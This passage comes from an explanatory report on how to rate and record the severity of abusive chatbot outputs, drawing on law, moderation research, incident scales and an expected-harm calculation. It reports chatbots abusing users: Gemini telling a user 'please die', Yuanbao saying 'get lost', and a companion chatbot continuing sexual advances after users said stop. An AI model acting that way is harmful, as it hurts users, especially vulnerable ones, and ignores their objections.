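The table shows how each rule would apply to the two adults described at the start of this section if they lived where the rule applies and used a service it covers, except where the rule excludes ordinary chatbots or adults.

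| Rule | Startled but unharmed | Attempts suicide and survives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report, as the chatbot isn't high-risk | No report, for the same reason |
| EU code of practice | A near miss at most | Report within 15 days if a link is reasonably likely |
| EU product liability, newer products | No claim | Possible claim without proof of carelessness |
| California's SB 243 | Claim unlikely | Possible claim if the protocol was inadequate |
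| Adam's Law and New York's October 2026 law | No protection for adults | No protection for adults |
| UK criminal offences | None, as nobody intended harm | None, for the same reason |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Possible breach, through harm to dignity | Probable breach |
| Chinese Civil Code | Perhaps an apology | Damages if the company was at fault |
| Common-law negligence | No claim | Possible claim, with causation in dispute |

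In five of the nine rows, the outcome depends heavily on who read the message, although the company did the same thing in both cases. This makes sense for compensation, since the startled reader has little harm to compensate. It makes less sense for incident reports, because the European Commission's draft guidance describes the reporting duty for high-risk systems as an early warning system, and a message urging suicide is a useful warning even when its first reader is unharmed.

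Reddy was worse off than the startled adult, but most of these rules would treat them both the same way. His clearest prospects would be an apology under Chinese law or $1,000 under California law, and to get the $1,000 he would still have to prove that Google had broken the statute.

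## How should the severity of an abusive output be rated?

An abusive output needs at least two severity ratings, one for the harm it did to its reader and one for the harm it could plausibly do to another reader. With a single rating, Gemini's "please die" message looks either fairly minor, because Vidhay Reddy apparently recovered, or as severe as if it had caused a death, which it did not. No published scale appears to be designed for unprompted abuse, and people disagree a lot about how severe related kinds of content are.

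### What makes people judge content as worse

Most research on severity comes from social media, where companies have to decide which harmful posts to deal with first. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 experts, mostly in content policy and moderation, and 12 ordinary users. Each person took 20 cards describing kinds of content, sorted them from most to least severe, and explained their choices aloud. One card covered bullying and harassment, and another gave the example of urging people to kill themselves.

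The researchers were more interested in the reasons for the rankings than in the rankings themselves. They identified four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational (damage to reputation or relationships) and financial. Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe. One expert ranked it above emotional harm because it is "most measurable and proximate", but a harm isn't more severe just because it is easier to measure.

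They also identified factors that raise or lower severity. The paper counts eight but describes nine, because it discusses the medium separately.

| Factor | What participants thought made harm worse | Gemini's message to Reddy |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Being the target rather than a viewer | He was the target |
| Intent | Apparent malice | The model had none |
| Agency | Having no choice | He hadn't asked for it |
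| Experience | A link to the rater's own life | Depends on the rater |
| Scale | More victims or more attackers | One reader, one message |
| Urgency | A need to act at once | Low for him, high for a suicidal reader |
| Vulnerability | Victims who can't protect themselves | An adult with his sister beside him |
| Medium | Images and video rather than text | Text |
| Sphere | No agreement on public or private | Private at first |

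Agency came up in 34 interviews, scale in 26 and vulnerability in 22. These counts don't measure how much weight participants gave each factor. Participants were divided on intent. Many thought it mattered for minor harms, such as a parent innocently posting a bath-time photo, but that impact mattered more when the harm was severe. On that view, the lack of malice behind an AI's "please die" does little to reduce its severity.

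Participants' severity rankings did not depend on how common the content was. They ranked child exploitation far above spam, although spam is much more common. This is a good reason to record frequency separately from severity.

### How rankings differ between countries

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries to measure how severe they considered 66 kinds of content. Each person rated a random half. Participants imagined seeing a post of each kind, then named a fine for the person who posted it and an amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers capped extreme answers, put everyone's amounts on a common scale, and averaged the fine and the removal amount.

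Severity rose roughly exponentially with rank in every country:

y = A × e^(kx)

The fitted curve is y = Ae^(kx), where y is the severity, x is the position counted up from the least severe kind, and A and k are constants fitted for each country. In the United States k was 0.029, so severity doubled about every 24 places (ln 2 / 0.029). In India k was 0.015, so it doubled about every 46 places.

When American participants used fines to rate the severity of harmful content, they rated child exploitation imagery, the worst kind, almost 15 times as severe as clickbait, the mildest. When they rated how upsetting the same content was on a five-point scale, the ratio was only 1.9. A short scale can therefore understate how severe people think the worst content is. But a fine also reflects blame, so the larger ratio is hard to apply to a chatbot that insults someone without intent.

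The table shows the median rank for three groups of content, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Country | Content involving vulnerable groups | Financial harm | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9 | 19 | 31 |
| Egypt | 18.5 | 22 | 31.5 |
| India | 13 | 16 | 36.5 |
| Indonesia | 16 | 19.5 | 23.5 |
| Philippines | 9 | 15.5 | 33 |
| Turkey | 9 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| United States | 5.5 | 15.5 | 30 |
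| Vietnam | 18 | 15 | 40.5 |

In every country, people ranked the typical financial harm, such as fraud, above the typical self-harm content. Self-harm content may have ranked lower because the group includes depictions of eating disorders as well as the promotion of suicide. These rankings would be a poor basis for deciding how seriously to take a message urging suicide. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that ordinary users may overlook some harms and that their views shouldn't be the gold standard for policy.

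Rankings also differed between countries for the kinds of content closest to chatbot abuse. Harassment ranked relatively high in Turkey and relatively low in Egypt. The promotion of suicide ranked lower in India and the Philippines than in other countries. Each country had only about 100 ratings per item, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Ratings from different countries were most alike for the mildest and the worst content and least alike for content in the middle, where much self-harm content falls. In *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected ratings of how harmful various prompts to AI systems were, individuals showed a similar pattern, disagreeing most at intermediate-to-high levels of harm. A company that serves many countries can't assume its own staff's sense of severity is typical.

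### Scales in use for AI

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker has classified 1,600 incidents. The tracker rates each one on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories that now include psychological harm.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a similar scale with only ten categories. They wanted the scale to cover psychological harm too, but none of the categories is specifically about it. The two closest to an abusive message are:

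| Level | Physical harm | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | At most moderately offensive, such as slurs |
| 2, minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | Hate speech, or misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | Targeted harassment or incitement affecting thousands |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Large coordinated attacks, mass radicalisation |
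| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Breakdown of society |

Yuanbao's "get lost" clearly belongs at level 1. Gemini's message is harder to place, because it is worse than a slur but reached only one person. If a reader killed himself after such a message, the physical harm would be rated level 3, the same as 99 deaths. Several weeks of fear and insomnia have no obvious place on the scale. The scale works for comparing risks to whole societies, but it is too coarse for rating harm to one person.

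The same rating can also mean very different things in different categories. In its account of how the tracker's ratings began, the AI Incident Database does not claim that levels are equivalent across categories. It also reports that in spot-checks in 2025, about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. These gaps were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. Ratings of psychological harm seem likely to have the same problem.

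*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested how such scales work in a warning system by applying eight criteria for escalating incidents to ten cases, including psychological harm from chatbots and a flood of sexual deepfakes. These two cases reached level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4, the threshold for escalation, in any category. Their main harms, such as distress and loss of dignity, did not fit the scales' descriptions. Both cases reached the threshold only when the researchers assessed many related events together.

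Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Distress from insults could not plausibly reach that level.

Content filters from Microsoft and Google grade only the words of a text. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, from safe to high severity. Google's cloud platform has offered separate scores for how likely a text is to be harassing and how severe the harassment would be.

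### Four rival rules

The severity of an abusive output could be rated by what happened to the reader, what could have happened, the content alone, or the expected harm across all users. Four cases help show how these rules differ. In the first, Yuanbao tells a programmer to "get lost". In the second, a resilient adult reads Gemini's message and is frightened for a few days. In the third, a suicidal teenager reads the same message. In the fourth, a companion chatbot keeps making sexual advances after its user has told it to stop.

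The case for rating an abusive output by the harm it caused is that a count of harms should measure actual suffering. Evidence can confirm or refute such a rating, which also identifies the people who need help. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that mental health professionals use a similar approach, judging severity by how long symptoms last and how much they disrupt someone's life.

But outcomes depend partly on luck. If a friend happens to phone the teenager a minute after the message arrives, the message's rating may fall from the highest to one of the lowest, even though the company's failure is the same. Applying the rule also requires facts that databases usually lack, as in the Yuanbao case.

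Rating an output by the harm it could have caused removes most of this luck and gives a warning before anyone dies. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded bad medical recommendations this way, on a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm to death. When two clinicians disagreed, the more severe grade was used.

That approach makes sense for a wrong drug dose, which has fairly predictable effects. Insults are harder to rate, since almost any insult could conceivably cause severe harm to someone already in distress. Unless the scale requires a minimum likelihood of harm, "get lost" would get the same grade as "please die". Ratings that combine potential and actual harm are also ambiguous. CSET's first severity scale, still on the AI Incident Database, called harm critical if many people "were or were almost killed",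 so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether anyone died.

The severity of an abusive output is easiest to rate by its content. A company can grade a message within a second, before the user sees it if necessary, without asking about the user's mental health. It can also apply the same standard to everyone, which matters when it has millions of outputs to sort.

Severity is hard to rate because the same words can harm some users more than others. Revealing Reality's *How people are harmed online*, based on in-depth interviews, compares harmful content to a can of petrol, whose danger depends on where it is and who has access to it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots' advice on health and money scored 5 out of 7 for safety when rated without any information about the user, but 3 when rated for highly vulnerable users. The size of this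 gap may not carry over to abusive outputs, because the study tested advice and used an AI model as the rater.

Content ratings would also miss the companion chatbot's worst behavior, which is continuing after the user tells it to stop. A request for a selfie might look mild on its own, but not after the user has typed "stop" ten times.

A developer deciding what to fix first would naturally rank failures by expected harm, which is how often a failure happens multiplied by the average harm it does. The developer can then compare a common nuisance with a rare disaster. However, nobody has the numbers to calculate expected harm, and it reflects the product more than the message, because the same sentence would be rated more severe whenever the product gained users.

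| Case | What happened | What could have happened | Content alone | Expected harm across users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get lost" | Negligible or unknown | Low | Low | Low unless very common |
| Gemini's message, resilient adult | Minor | Grave | High | Depends on rate and readers |
| Gemini's message, suicidal teenager | Minor to fatal | Grave | High | Same as for the adult |
| Persistent sexual advances | Minor to serious | Serious | Low to high for each message | High if many users receive them |

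If the rater doesn't know who is reading, only the outcome rule can give the adult and the teenager different ratings, and only once the outcomes are known. Each rule is useful for a different decision: outcomes for compensation and help, potential harm for warnings, content for quick sorting, and expected harm for setting priorities. A company that used only one rule would make some of these decisions badly.

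### An expected-harm calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows what expected harm depends on. Let

H = N × p × [(1 − s) × d + s × c × w]

N is the number of conversations a year, and p is the chance that a conversation contains an extreme message like Gemini's. A share s of readers is at risk, and each of the others loses d days of healthy life to brief distress. The message raises an at-risk reader's chance of dying by c, and each reader who dies loses w days. For simplicity, the formula leaves out brief distress among at-risk readers.

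Converting distress into lost days of healthy life requires a disability weight, a number between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). The Global Burden of Disease study uses these weights to compare illnesses. Salomon and colleagues based the study's 2015 weights on surveys of about 60,000 people, who read short descriptions of two people with health problems and chose the healthier one. Mild anxiety disorder got a weight of 0.03, severe anxiety disorder 0.523 and severe depression 0.658. Multiplying the weight by the duration gives the loss, so 100 days of severe depression count as 65.8 lost days of healthy life.

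There is no disability weight for the fear that follows an insult, so the example uses the weight for mild anxiety, 0.03. It assumes two days of distress, so d is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 days. The other inputs are 100 billion conversations, a rate of one in 100 million, 0.15% of readers at risk, a one-in-1,000 chance of death and 50 lost years per death (18,250 days). The share at risk matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. The rest are hypothetical.

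With these inputs, 1,000 people a year receive an extreme message:

1,000 × [0.9985 × 0.06 + 0.0015 × 0.001 × 18,250] ≈ 60 + 27 = 87 days

Brief distress accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Days lost | High value | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 10 billion | 9 | 1 trillion | 873 |
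| Rate of abuse (p) | 1 in 10 billion | 0.9 | 1 in 10 million | 873 |
| Share at risk (s) | 0.05% | 69 | 5% | 970 |
| Brief distress (d) | One hour, mild anxiety | 29 | Two days, severe anxiety | 1,072 |
| Added chance of death (c) | 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 1 in 20 | 1,429 |
| Loss from serious harm (w) | Six months of severe depression, no death | 60 | 70 years of life | 98 |

The severity of a single message depends on the four inputs other than the rate and the number of conversations, which affect only how many people receive such a message. In the original example, a message causes an average loss of 0.087 days of healthy life, or about two hours. The rate has the widest range, because it multiplies all the other inputs and nobody has measured it.

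Of those four inputs, the added chance of death gives the highest total and is the hardest to narrow down, since no ethical experiment could measure it. With the other inputs unchanged, the danger to at-risk readers outweighs everyone else's distress if the message kills more than about one in 460 at-risk readers. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether the true rate is above or below that.

The calculation is therefore more useful for finding out what matters than for producing a score. For instance, it suggests that a developer who can halve the chance of such messages reaching suicidal users should do so even if the overall rate stays the same. In the example, this would save about 14 days, compared with about 30 from halving everyone else's distress, but it would save about 680 days if c were one in 20.

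### Do many small harms add up to a grave one?

Many philosophers would reject the formula because it adds up days lost by different people. Suppose "get lost" causes an hour of distress with a weight of 0.03, or 0.00125 lost days. Then 14.6 million such insults would count as much as one death, and the formula would give a company that could prevent only one or the other no reason to choose the death.

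T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example against this kind of addition in 1998. A technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue the technician however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

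Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that small benefits to enough people can outweigh a death. People accept a few more road deaths for the convenience of higher speed limits, which suggests that they already make this trade. A defender of Scanlon could reply that drivers benefit from the same roads that put them at risk, whereas the suicidal teenager gets nothing from other people's convenience.

In 2014, Alex Voorhoeve proposed a middle position, in which smaller harms can add up and outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant when compared with it. On this view, many cases of lasting depression might together outweigh one death, but no number of "get lost" messages would. It is hard to decide how serious a smaller harm must be to count as relevant.

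The dispute is mostly about small harms to different people, and repeated harm to the same person is much less controversial. A user who receives an unwanted sexual message every day for a year may suffer far more than 365 times the harm of one message, because dread builds up. Rating each message separately would leave out this added harm, even if every rating were correct.

Ratings on a five-level severity scale can't simply be added or averaged. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses ratings of AI incidents from 0 to 5, notes that the levels give an order but don't justify treating the gaps between them as equal. Five incidents at level 1 don't equal one at level 5, and an average of 3 could describe five moderate incidents or a mixture of insults and catastrophes. *AI Harmonics*, by Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), likewise proposes a measure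 that uses only the order of severity levels.

The simplest solution is to publish the number of incidents at each severity level rather than a total. Readers who think small harms add up can apply their own weights, and others can look at the most serious incidents.

### Too many insults, or too few

If every insult counted as an incident, incident databases could become unusable. ChatGPT users receive roughly a trillion replies a year. At the rate an automated grader marked GPT-5.4 replies as harassment, 63.4 per 100,000, that would produce about 630 million entries a year, most of which would not be unprompted abuse of the user. Simon Mylius, who developed the MIT tracker's classification tool, told TIME that the AI Incident Database's lack of structure already made patterns very hard to see.

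This is a strong objection to giving every insult its own entry, but not to counting insults. Gomez and colleagues point to banks, which track their fraud losses against a normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. A developer could do the same with abusive outputs. If insults became five times as common after an update, the increase would be worth reporting even if no single insult was.

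Choosing the normal level is hard because a developer that has always tolerated a high rate of abuse would have a high baseline and might never trigger the alarm. Gomez and colleagues want agreed categories of harm and continuous monitoring first, so that companies don't quietly set their own standards.

The opposite approach is to count only diagnosed illness. This would keep databases small, exclude exaggerated complaints, and fit much of the law, which already requires serious injury. But it would leave out Reddy's fear and poor sleep. It would also leave out the harassment of hundreds of Replika users, unless some of them saw a clinician who recorded what the chatbot had done. It would undercount harm to people without access to care and omit near misses.

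A better rule would give an output its own entry if it caused more than brief distress, could plausibly contribute to serious harm, or continued after the user objected. Anything milder would go into the developer's regular counts. Gemini's message and the companion chatbot's harassment would get entries under this rule, while "get lost" would be counted in a quarterly total. The first few cases of a new kind of insult might still deserve entries, because they can reveal a fault before it spreads.

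### Two scores, with the facts behind them

The OECD distinguishes incidents, which cause actual harm, from hazards, which could cause harm. Perset and Aranda extend the scale for actual harm up to an "AI disaster". The same distinction could also work for individual outputs, with one score for actual harm and one for potential harm.

Severity could be rated on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 would mean that someone had checked and found no harm, and "unknown" would be a separate rating. Level 1 would be distress that passes within a day, level 2 distress or poor sleep for several days, and level 3 symptoms that last weeks or disrupt ordinary life. Level 4 would cover serious self-harm or hospital admission, and level 5 a death.

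The actual score would record the worst effect that the evidence reasonably links to the output. The potential score would record the worst effect the output could plausibly have on the product's users, along with a rough likelihood. Without the likelihood, raters would have to either ignore a remote chance of death or treat death as the typical result.

The record would include five more fields to explain the scores. The table fills in the whole record for each of the four cases, using illustrative scores, not measured ones.

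| Field | "Get lost" | Gemini's message, resilient adult | Gemini's message, suicidal teenager | Persistent sexual advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual severity | Unknown | 2 | Unknown until someone checks | 1 to 3, from users' reports |
| Potential severity | 1 | 5, very unlikely | 5, more likely | 3, or higher for some users |
| Directed at the user? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solicited? | No | No | No | No, once the user has objected |
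| Repeated? | Twice in two hours | No | No | Yes |
| Known vulnerability | None known | None known | Suicidal thoughts | Varies |
| Follow-up | None published | After a few days | Urgent | After weeks and months |

Without a directedness field, a story about a murder could be mistaken for a death threat. The solicitation field keeps role-play that the user requested from being counted as unprompted abuse, and it needs a "partly" option for users who asked for romance but not for what followed. The repetition field should also record whether the user objected, since that distinguishes a chatbot that made two errors from one that continued after the user said no.

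Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting the severity rating for the user's vulnerability, because the same content can do very different harm to different people. This makes sense for potential severity. Adjusting actual severity too would count vulnerability twice, since any extra harm a vulnerable user suffers already raises that score.

Information about a user's vulnerability is also sensitive. Users shouldn't have to reveal their psychiatric history to report an insult, and a public database shouldn't publish that history. "Not known" would often be the right entry for vulnerability, and raters shouldn't take it to mean that the user was safe.

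The first report may come within minutes of the abusive output, when nobody can know whether the distress will last. A developer could therefore check on the user several times over the following month and offer immediate help to anyone at risk. The record should include the date of the latest check. Some users won't want to hear from the company again, so replying should be optional, and users who don't reply shouldn't be recorded as recovered.

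The potential score would be the weakest part of the system, because experts disagree about such judgements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect, well below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. It was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Some raters' averages differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

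Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care, such as putting safety first or keeping the user engaged. They would probably agree much more about "please die", because no approach to psychiatric care supports saying that to a user. Milder outputs would be harder to rate, such as a contemptuous remark to someone who has just described a relapse.

A language model could help find harmful outputs, but people should then rate their severity. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for replies by simulated AI counsellors with two experts' verdicts on 100 dialogues. The model's scores matched the experts' verdicts on whether a reply was harmful 78% to 87% of the time, but agreement was only fair after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.33 to 0.39). The model flagged over 90% of the replies that the experts called harmful.

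Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving experts' disagreements instead of averaging their judgments. For an abusive output, a database could publish each rater's potential score with a one-sentence explanation. If two raters choose 2 and one chooses 5, the 5 may reflect a danger the others overlooked, and an average of 3 would hide it. At least one rater should come from outside the company, which has an interest in low scores.
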